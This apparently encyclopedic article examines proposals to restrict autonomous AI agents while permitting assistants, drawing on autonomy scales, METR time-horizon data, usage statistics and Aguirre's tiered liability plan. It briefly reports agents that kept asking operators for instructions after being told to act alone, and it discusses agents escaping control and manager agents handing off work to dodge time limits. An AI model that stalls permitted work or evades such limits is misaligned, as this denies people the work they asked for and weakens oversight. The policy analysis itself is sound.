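# Restricting the autonomous use of permitted language models

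## Assistants, agents and the models they share

Restrictions on autonomous use are proposed rules that would let people keep using existing AI language models as assistants, which answer one message at a time, but would limit their use as agents, which carry out long series of actions without a person directing each step. The idea has developed alongside campaigns to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Anyone drafting such a ban has to specify what happens to models already in use, and some drafters would base the rules on how people use a model, regardless of how capable it is.

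A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training a network on text. Given a piece of text, the model computes a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it keeps nothing after it finishes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes such a model as a "stateless inference engine". A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because the chat software sends the earlier conversation through the model again with each new message.

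### One request, two uses

Suppose a company's billing software charges some customers twice when they change plans mid-month, and an engineer there wants to find and fix the fault.

She can open a chat window, paste in the two hundred lines of code that calculate invoices, and describe the complaint. The model returns six corrected lines and an explanation that the code adds the price of the new plan but never subtracts the unused days of the old one. She reads the lines and notices that they would also give a credit to customers on annual contracts, who are not owed one. The model couldn't account for this because nobody had pasted in the contract terms. She points out the problem, gets a second version, copies it into the company's code, runs the tests and releases the change that afternoon. Used this way, the model is an assistant, because a person reads each answer and decides what happens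 next, and the output has no effect until she uses it.

The engineer now puts the same model, with the same weights, in a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop and gives it memory, tools and access to other systems. A tool is a function that the scaffold runs when the model calls it, and the engineer provides tools for reading files, changing files and running commands. She adds credentials: a password for the customer database and a key that releases new code to the live system. Then she types one sentence telling the model to find out why customers are paying twice and to fix it, and goes to lunch while it works.

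The model still produces only text. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on the memory of software agents, explains that some of the tokens a model can produce encode a function call. The system runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In the billing case, the first output might be a call to search the code for the word "invoice", and the second a call to open one of the files it found. Forty steps later, the system has reproduced the double charge on a test account, changed the code, failed two tests, changed the code again, looked up the affected customers and released the repair. The model in its scaffold is now an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes a standalone model, which answers in one pass, from an agent, which works over many stages inside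 a scaffold whose control flow determines when to continue and when to stop.

Two decisions are no longer the engineer's. The first is what text goes into the model. In the chat, she picked the two hundred lines herself. In the loop, as *Memorix* describes it, the software loads some standing instruction files at the start, and ordinary files enter the text only when the agent opens them. The second is what "fix it" covers, including whether it covers refunds. If the credentials allow refunds, the model may output a command to issue four hundred of them, and the scaffold will run it. The engineer might have agreed to this, but the set-up doesn't require her approval.

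She can change that without altering the model. She might have the scaffold wait for her approval before any payment, or run the whole job in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a system from reaching anything outside it. The sandbox could be a machine with no network connection, holding a copy of the code and some invented customers. The agent could take the same forty steps there, unwatched, without charging anyone. Writers on the subject define autonomy in competing ways, but here it means the degree to which an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. The agent's autonomy would be as high as before. Its authority, meaning what its accounts, credentials, budgets and tools permit it to do, would shrink to almost nothing. Its capability, meaning what it can do when given the means and the opportunity, would not change.

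The industry took a while to settle on what "agent" means. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, complained from a conference held by the AI company Anthropic that speaker after speaker had used the word without defining it, until Hannah Moran of Anthropic offered "models using tools in a loop". Willison's *Building effective agents* also passes on a finer distinction, which he credits to Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance and calls the model at each one, whereas in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A billing department has a workflow if it runs every complaint through a model to summarise it, then to sort it, then to draft a reply. This case is hard to classify as either an assistant or an agent, because no person approves the steps and the model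 does not choose them.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the core of a scaffold as a sixteen-line procedure. The program waits for an event, such as a message, then assembles a prompt from the agent's identity, its stored memory and a description of its tools. It runs the model repeatedly, up to a maximum number of rounds, and whenever the output is a tool call, it runs the tool and appends the result. When a stopping condition holds, it stops and returns the messages. Commercial products add much more, but a competent programmer could write the core in an afternoon.

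Models and scaffolds can also be easily separated and recombined. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) ran three leading models through two different scaffolds, with identical instructions to check saved notes before answering and to write new ones afterwards. One scaffold gave its model three tools, named Read, Write and Bash, which runs commands on the computer. The other gave a matching set to models from two rival companies. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes an agent at step *t* as its weights, θₜ, together with its scaffold, Σₜ, and its behaviour depends on both. Only the scaffold changed between the engineer's chat and her lunch break.

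### How large a job an agent can finish

A billing fault is a modest job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how large a job agents can manage, and its unit is the time horizon: the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Finally it fits a curve to the results, giving the chance of success for each length of task. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the horizon and *β* a number for how sharply success falls away as tasks get longer, the curve can be written as

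P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

which comes to one half when *t* equals *h*. The average hides a good deal of unevenness. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Between those dates, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in January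 2026 and about twelve hours for its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The one-hour and 27-hour figures imply a doubling every four months or so, but this is only a rough check on the rate because they come from different sets of tasks.

METR's "27 hours" measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person would need to do it. METR rejects outright the reading that an agent can be left running for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and at five times human speed, a 27-hour task would take under five and a half hours. An agent's running time can also be much longer than the task length METR assigns. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, though an agent working through them one after another might run unattended for days. A law that capped running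 time would therefore limit something that METR's chart does not measure.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. That range includes the rougher figure of about a work week for recent models, which Faisal (2026) takes from the news outlet The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal also notes that the human times in the new task set are mostly estimates. Fithian (2026),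 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different concern, that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but it matters less for the growth since March 2025, when horizons were already above that range.

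Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, and agents do worse at it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Faisal describes a similar result at METR, where staff asked models to design evaluations and judged none of them good enough to use. He also cites the investor Ramez Naam, who calculated from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind how long a real task can be if models are to complete it 80% of the time. The answer was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. These results suggest that an agent cannot yet take over an engineer's job. Leaving an agent alone with an engineer's credentials can still be risky, because a run that fails after two hours may already have changed the database.

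### What a ban does with the models that exist

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to build or run AI above some level of general ability. The American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would apply to AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that a British bill from the same month, which the government does not support, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating such systems.

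A ban on superintelligence cannot name a separate substance, as a chemical weapons treaty can name sarin, because the leading developers are working toward superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose models that draft letters and repair billing code. A ban on all general-purpose models would shut down tools that people rely on, which its sponsors do not want. Casar said that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A ban on superintelligence alone would allow today's models and their successors to keep working unattended, on longer and longer jobs, until somebody establishes that one of them is superintelligent.

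Keeping the assistants and restricting the agents looks like a compromise. The bills respond to a fear of what Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, calls "increasingly powerful systems escaping human control". An escape would consist of actions, such as copying files, opening accounts or spending money. A model that only outputs text on an engineer's screen takes none of these actions by itself. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has based a proposal on this idea, exempting what he calls passive systems. A rule about use also has the practical advantage that nobody needs to measure intelligence to apply it. An inspector can check whether a system holds credentials and whether anyone approves its steps.

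The arrangement gives up some of the labour that AI saves, since much of that saving comes from not having to watch it. It also depends heavily on a person checking the model's answers before using them. If an engineer pastes every answer into the live system unread, she is doing by hand what the scaffold did in software, yet her model would still legally count as an assistant.

The billing case offers some reason to think a law could restrict agents while keeping assistants legal, even though both use the same weights. The file access, the database password and the loop were all outside the model, and the engineer could remove any of them and still use the chat window. But she could restore them just as quickly, and so could anyone else with access to the model and a few dozen lines of code. Each improvement to the weights may make the model both a better assistant and a more capable agent.

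## What autonomy means and how it differs from capability

A law that restricts agents and leaves assistants alone needs a measure of autonomy that does not rise whenever the model improves. Whether such a measure exists depends largely on how autonomy is defined. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures an agent's autonomy by how far its design lets it work "without user involvement". This comes close to acting without a person's direction or approval, except that the paper allows the user to be another AI.

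Some definitions of autonomy include capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) starts from similar wording but measures autonomy by how complex a task an agent can reliably finish without help. On that measure, a more capable model is more autonomous, so nobody could limit autonomy without limiting capability. Aguirre's description of passive systems as having very little *ability* to act without direct human control leaves some of the same ambiguity. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), uses a different definition, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. A thermostat in an empty building would then have almost no autonomy, though it runs unsupervised for years. That may be a sensible way to think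 about learning, but it is little use to a regulator worried about unsupervised action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises the model. This fits the case of the billing engineer, whose model had almost no autonomy in the chat window and a lot over lunch.

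### One property without the others

Autonomy is easy to confuse with capability, generality (breadth across different kinds of task) and authority, which often accompany it. A fifty-line trading bot that buys a share when its price drops below a moving average and sells when it rises above is highly autonomous, because it trades all day without anyone's approval. But it has very little capability, since it can't read a headline, and no generality. It does have authority, because it holds a brokerage account. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that lacks even authority. It can call only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background, doing sums that no user checks.

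A strong model with no tools is the reverse case. It may be able to plan a company's migration to a new database, but it does nothing between messages and has no account on any system. A small, unreliable model with access to a bank account has authority without much capability or autonomy if the owner must confirm each payment. If the owner turns off the confirmations, the system becomes dangerous mainly because the model is unreliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, in which an agent linked to a bank account to make purchases could also drain the account.

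A system can also be general without being skilled, like an old chatbot that answers questions on cooking, tax and Portuguese grammar but gets most of them wrong. Goal-directedness is also distinct from autonomy. A chess program analysing a position searches millions of continuations for a way to win, but a person has to move the pieces.

Real agents show the same separations less cleanly. In an overnight test in *GenericAgent* (2026), the agent started work once its user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and it chose its own tasks. It had a great deal of autonomy but little authority, because a preset policy confined it to inspection, reporting, making tools and reversible maintenance on the local machine, and ruled out payments and publishing. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) had the means to act on their own, including timers that could wake them, but rarely did so. They asked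 their operators for detailed instructions, even when an operator had told them to act autonomously. Technical faults may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers fixed the set-up.

### Three scales

Numbered levels of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely to the levels now used for self-driving cars. The recent scales for AI agents also use numbered levels but differ in what the levels measure.

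Mitchell and colleagues grade a system by how far the model controls the flow of the program around it.

| Level, from lowest to highest | What the model's output does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no effect on what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Selects one of the paths a developer wrote | How each function works |
| Tool call | Selects a function and its inputs | Which functions the program performs |
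| Multi-step agent | Determines whether to continue and what comes next | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Supplies new code, which the system runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues argue against building systems at the top level, full autonomy. They reviewed the literature and current products for fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security, and asked how the benefits and risks to each change as the level rises. Some risks, such as false output, come from the model and are present at every level, though errors compound once a system acts on them. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people hand over control. At the lower four levels, developers control the code that an agent can reach, so they can block contact with outsiders, but an agent that writes and runs its own code can open security breaches that no developer foresaw. Some benefits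 also grow with autonomy, especially the amount of help a user gets. But Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, and they conclude that developers should build semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people caught the error by checking one warning system against another.

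They also answer people who want fully autonomous systems to help understand human intelligence or offset human error, or because artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and might help with hunger and climate change. They reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

The argument that risk rises as people give up control is persuasive, although it rests on the authors' judgement of each value rather than a count of harms. But rising risk alone doesn't show where to stop. For that, the authors need the premise that the last step, to full autonomy, brings no benefit, which is the weakest part of their argument. Feng and colleagues suggest that full autonomy might be justified when the material is so complex that a person's interventions would introduce errors, or when the agent works in a closed environment where its actions have no outside effect.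 The missile example supports keeping people in charge of catastrophic decisions, but it is less relevant to routine work such as handling invoices.

Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy in two different ways. Their table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, but their text reserves full autonomy for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". The billing agent meets the table's definition as soon as it rewrites the invoice code and runs the tests, even if it is inside a sandbox and the engineer approves every command. Whether it meets the text's definition depends on what the constraints are. The text's definition is a more plausible basis for a ban, but it makes the top level depend on authority and containment as much as on autonomy.

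Feng and colleagues grade a system's autonomy by the user's role. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same, and change only how the user and the agent divide the work. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for a search term or a summary. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits a shared plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks which literature to read more deeply, and the user can comment but not take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log and an off-switch.

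This scale is the best suited to a rule about use, because the same weights can be used at any level. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. They also note that neighbouring levels can carry similar risks, for example if one agent can earn money by itself at level 5 and another can do so at level 4 after one simple approval.

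Their proposed test, though, also measures capability. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The level therefore reflects the least help the agent needs to pass. A better model behind the same interface could move the agent from level 3 to level 5, although nobody has given it any more freedom. A test closer to their definition would withhold the user's answers and record whether the agent stops.

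Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving scale. At A.0 the system can act only as dictated by its principal, the person or body it acts for. At A.1 it automates one task under direct oversight. At A.2 it automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, with oversight when those circumstances don't hold, and at A.5 it does everything without oversight or control. They regard A.5 as undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its aims are robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited.

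Autonomy is one of their four dimensions. The others are generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Goal complexity rises as an agent becomes able to break a goal into subgoals and balance them. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. They rate a Go-playing program, two language models of the early 2020s and a self-driving car from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

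| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude get the same autonomy score and differ on everything else, while the car is more autonomous than Claude and less general. If autonomy were just another name for capability, the autonomy scores would track the others more closely. The scores are the authors' judgements, however. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for autonomy because it generates its responses independently, even though those responses have no effect until a person uses them. A law that used this scale would therefore have to set its exemption for assistants at some level above zero.

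Products can be hard to place at a single level on any of the scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 widely used agents on the user-role scale and found that most of them cover a range. Within one chat product, ordinary conversation can be level 1 while a long research task runs at levels 3 to 5. Business platforms are at levels 1 or 2 while an employee designs an agent, and often at 3 to 5 once an incoming email can trigger the agent. Browser agents were at levels 4 and 5, and two of them gave the user no way to intervene during a task. Yet *Defining AI Agents* (2026), published seven months later, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Both can be right, because an agent that nobody can steer during one task may still be far from doing every task without oversight. A statute that used the term "fully autonomous" without defining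 it would invite the same disagreement in court.

### What a rule could count

An inspector can't measure a user's role directly, but could count the hours an agent runs, the steps it takes between approvals, the tools it has and the actions it cannot undo. The inspector could also establish who set the subgoals, with more effort. Companies and researchers now have figures for several of these.

Anthropic measured how long each turn of Claude Code, its coding agent, ran before the agent finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that people were also learning to leave the agent alone. *The Shift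 to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports the total time each person's agents were active in a day on Codex, OpenAI's agent, counting overlapping agents separately and including pauses of up to 30 minutes. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

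So an "hour of running time" could mean an unbroken stretch or a daily total, and the two are very different. Both sets of figures also leave out much of the least supervised use, since Johnston and colleagues exclude jobs that a script starts and Anthropic's turn lengths cover only interactive sessions. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one such job, an overnight run in which agents built eleven features of his phone app, one after another. The job lasted 14.6 hours by the clock. The model was working for 26% of that, about 3.8 hours, and the rest went on things like running tests. Dividing the total time among the eleven features gives about 80 minutes each. Whether a two-hour limit on "continuous operation" would apply to him depends on which of these times the law counts. Any such limit would also allow more work as models get faster.

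The number of steps a system takes between approvals is closer to what autonomy means. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample of 86 systems was recruited largely through AI events and professional networks, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating the results as fixed rates of prevalence. The survey ended in October 2025, so the share may well be lower now. Anthropic's data show Claude Code users moving away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets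 this as a change from approving actions to watching and stepping in, which seems plausible, though experienced users may also be attempting harder work.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, offers a ratio that a regulator could adapt:

R = (number of mandatory human gates) / (number of consequential decisions)

R is difficult to calculate because its denominator depends on which decisions count as consequential. If the billing agent takes forty steps and the engineer must approve one of them, the release of new code, R is 1/40 when every step counts. If only the release and the refunds count, R is 1/2. Someone therefore has to list the consequential decisions, and R is reliable only if that list is sound.

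Still, counting *mandatory* gates has an advantage over counting how often people step in, because the rule fixes the number of gates. People intervene for different reasons. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes users correcting an agent's approach, rejecting finished work, and interrupting an agent that had started installing software when asked to edit a text file. Interventions can also fall as models improve. *SWE-Together* (2026) found that better-performing agents received fewer corrections from a simulated user. Inside Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A rule that measured interventions would therefore record rising autonomy whenever models improved, even if nobody's permissions had changed.

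The range of tools and the reversibility of actions describe authority more than autonomy. The number of tools is a poor measure of authority, because one tool that runs any command on a computer can do more than fifty narrow ones. Reversibility is more informative but easier to dispute. An engineer can roll back a release of code within minutes. A company can reverse four hundred refunds in its ledger, but the effect on the customers is harder to undo. Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and judged that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, but Anthropic's checks showed that the model tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

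Who sets the subgoals is perhaps the best indicator of autonomy and the hardest to inspect. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) grades systems by who carries out a task, who breaks it into parts, who starts it and who may change the division of work. In the billing case, the engineer started the job and the agent did nearly all the rest. An inspector might learn some of this from the scaffold, the code that runs the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring that code, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept this as a preliminary check but object that code doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. For example, the code might include an "approve" button without showing whether the user checks the work before pressing it.

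### Four hard cases

Suppose the engineer's scaffold stops 500 times for approval and she approves all 500 actions unread. Every consequential decision has a gate, so R equals 1, and the user-role scale still classes her as an approver. Mitchell and colleagues' scale describes only the software, so her behavior doesn't affect it. Yet in substance nobody has supervised the agent. How often people behave like this is an empirical question, but a definition can exclude such approvals by counting only those where the person had the information and time to refuse. Timestamps would help, since 500 approvals in ten minutes allow 1.2 seconds each, but they would not catch someone who waits a minute and then approves without looking. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, saying that it adds friction without necessarily adding safety, and would instead ask whether people are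 in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in the answer. Its proposal also requires somebody to be watching, which the engineer could not do while she was at lunch.

If she instead carries out a chat assistant's instructions exactly, by hand, the model still counts as an assistant, even though it set all the subgoals, because she performs every step and could decline any of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale covers this case under "mediated" environments, where a system affects the world only through people. They rate comprehensive control over a mediated environment as highly as intermediate control over a physical one, so a model can have a lot of influence with little autonomy. Working by hand is also slower and harder to scale than using an agent, since forty steps take her all afternoon and a thousand such jobs need a thousand people.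 A rule on agents is probably right to leave this case out, because it would otherwise be regulating a person's decision to follow advice. This exclusion means that a sufficiently persuasive assistant remains legal.

Many short chats linked by a shared notes file are harder to excuse, because commercial agents already work much like this. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an "always-on" agent spends most of its time asleep. An event or a timer wakes it, and it works for a while and saves what happened before going back to sleep. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a computer that starts a new session five times a day to work on eight of his software projects. A one-hour limit on each session might never affect an arrangement that has lasted five months. Whether the sessions count as one agent should depend on what starts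 the next one. If a timer does, the sessions and the notes together make up one long-running agent. If a person reads the notes each time and decides whether to go on, it is an assistant with a memory, but a person who only ever types "continue" is approving work without reading it. Holloran reviews the proposed changes before merging them into his projects, so a rule could measure how much work accumulates between his reviews. Enforcing that rule from outside would be difficult. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers' software into sessions, and a notes file on the customer's own computer might make a long project look like a series of unrelated questions.

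When many agents work on one job, it is unclear even what to measure. Blahunka's night involved one manager agent, eleven coding agents and twenty-two reviews, half of them by a rival company's model, for a total of 34 transcripts. The manager agent approved each plan. Feng and colleagues allow an AI to be the user, so each coding agent could rank as closely supervised even though no person approved anything. A legal definition would have to specify that the supervisor is a human and what counts as one system. If the time limit applies to each agent, a manager agent can hand the work to a new agent just before time runs out. If it applies to each person, it would restrict the OpenAI employee with 71 agent-hours a day, who may be supervising all of them properly. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, puts the number of agents on a separate axis, from a single agent to an orchestrator that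 works through a backlog and needs a person only when something fails.

The most workable approach seems to be to count everything that follows from one person's instruction as one system, whoever made the models. This would group Blahunka's 34 transcripts together. It would also group components from different companies. Staufer and colleagues found that one firm may supply the model, another the scaffold and a third the tools and permissions, and that none of them sees the whole system. The definition doesn't work when agents with different owners deal with each other. If one company's purchasing agent negotiates overnight with another company's sales agent, the agents are following instructions from two people, neither of whom asked for whatever the agents agree on.

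## Aguirre's proposal to exempt passive systems

Approval counts and running hours show how people use an agent today. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wants to exempt passive systems, would have regulators also consider what a system could do after a small change. He runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, but makes the proposal in his own name. In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the danger is greatest when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He defines autonomy as independence of action and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks, which is roughly capability. He calls the combination the triple intersection, and reads AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence".

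A system that lacks one of the three properties still needs people for some tasks. A self-driving car can't do accounting, and a chat model needs somebody to act on its answers. A system with all three could replace people entirely, and Aguirre expects it to take power from its owners rather than give them power.

The triple intersection is a better guide to the risk of losing control than to the risk of misuse. In *How to not build AGI*, the essay's chapter on policy, Aguirre concedes that an expert virology system should probably face tighter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Someone with bad intentions could carry out its advice themselves.

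### Three properties and five tiers

An appendix defines when each property counts as strong. The examples date from early 2025. GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI language models, AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and MuZero learned on its own to play board games and video games.

| Property | When it is strong | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system performs many-step tasks or takes complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to" | Self-driving cars and robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
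| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The number of strong properties a system has determines its risk tier. The upper tiers require a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system's risk stays below some level.

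| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case that national authorities approve, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
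| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the bound, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Over a computing limit | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit | Prohibited on the same terms |

A fifty-line trading bot would be in RT-1 solely because it is autonomous. MuZero would be in RT-2 because Aguirre counts it as both general and intelligent, which suggests that the definitions are loose.

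RT-4 depends on computing power, with limits of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training or 10²⁰ a second while running. The policy chapter applies these limits to the output of any model, so a chat assistant over either limit would be illegal, however passive it was. Aguirre also counts more computation than developers usually do. His total includes data preparation, later fine-tuning and, if a developer trains a small model on a larger model's output, the larger model's training. Nobody had trained a system above the limit when he wrote.

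### Who pays for harm

Regulation can take years, as with the European Union's AI Act, which took about three and a half years to get from proposal to law. Aguirre would start sooner by changing who pays when AI causes harm. Under the usual American rule, an injured person has to show that someone was at fault. Aguirre would remove that requirement for highly general, capable and autonomous systems by treating their creation and operation as an "abnormally dangerous" activity subject to strict liability, as the law already treats transporting explosives. Liability would also be joint and several, meaning that all the responsible companies would be liable and would have to divide the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order dangerous work to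 stop.

A safe harbour is a condition that puts a developer back under the ordinary rules. A system qualifies if it is weak (roughly, below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks) or passive. It also qualifies if its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, or if it uses at most a tenth of the computing limits. The developer need only supply credible estimates to meet the computing threshold, but for any other condition it must write a safety case and get an agency or an accredited auditor to approve it.

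If the billing agent deleted a year of customer records, the customers would ordinarily have to show who was careless, perhaps the engineer who handed over the database password or the developer of the model. Under strict liability, they could recover from the developer, and from any company hosting the model, without proving carelessness. Aguirre does not extend strict liability to end users, which probably spares the engineer, although she chose the credentials and left the agent unattended. The developer would have to allow for the worst scaffold that any customer might build. It would therefore have a reason to restrict what customers can do with the model, and the passive safe harbour is meant to reward it for doing so.

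### The same model as an assistant and as an agent

GPT-4 belongs in RT-1, since Aguirre lists it as strong only in generality. But people had already turned GPT-4 into an agent. Aguirre mentions AutoGPT, an early program that ran the model in a loop, and notes in a table of missing capabilities that language models "can be made agents via wrappers". In the same table, he gives a 90% chance that human-level agency will come from combining current methods with other known techniques, and a 5% chance that it will come from scaling up current methods alone.

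GPT-4 presumably falls outside the definition because it was a bad agent. Aguirre writes that the AI systems of the time were tool-like partly by design, but largely because they were not competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. He points out that errors multiply. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any error ruins the job, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, so a system that is 97% reliable at each step finishes twenty steps only about half the time. By the same formula, the forty-step billing repair would succeed about 30% of the time at 97% reliability and about 82% of the time at 99.5%. Real agents can beat the formula by noticing and correcting mistakes, as the billing agent did when its tests failed. Still, a modest gain in reliability can make a model strongly autonomous under Aguirre's definition without anyone giving it more freedom.

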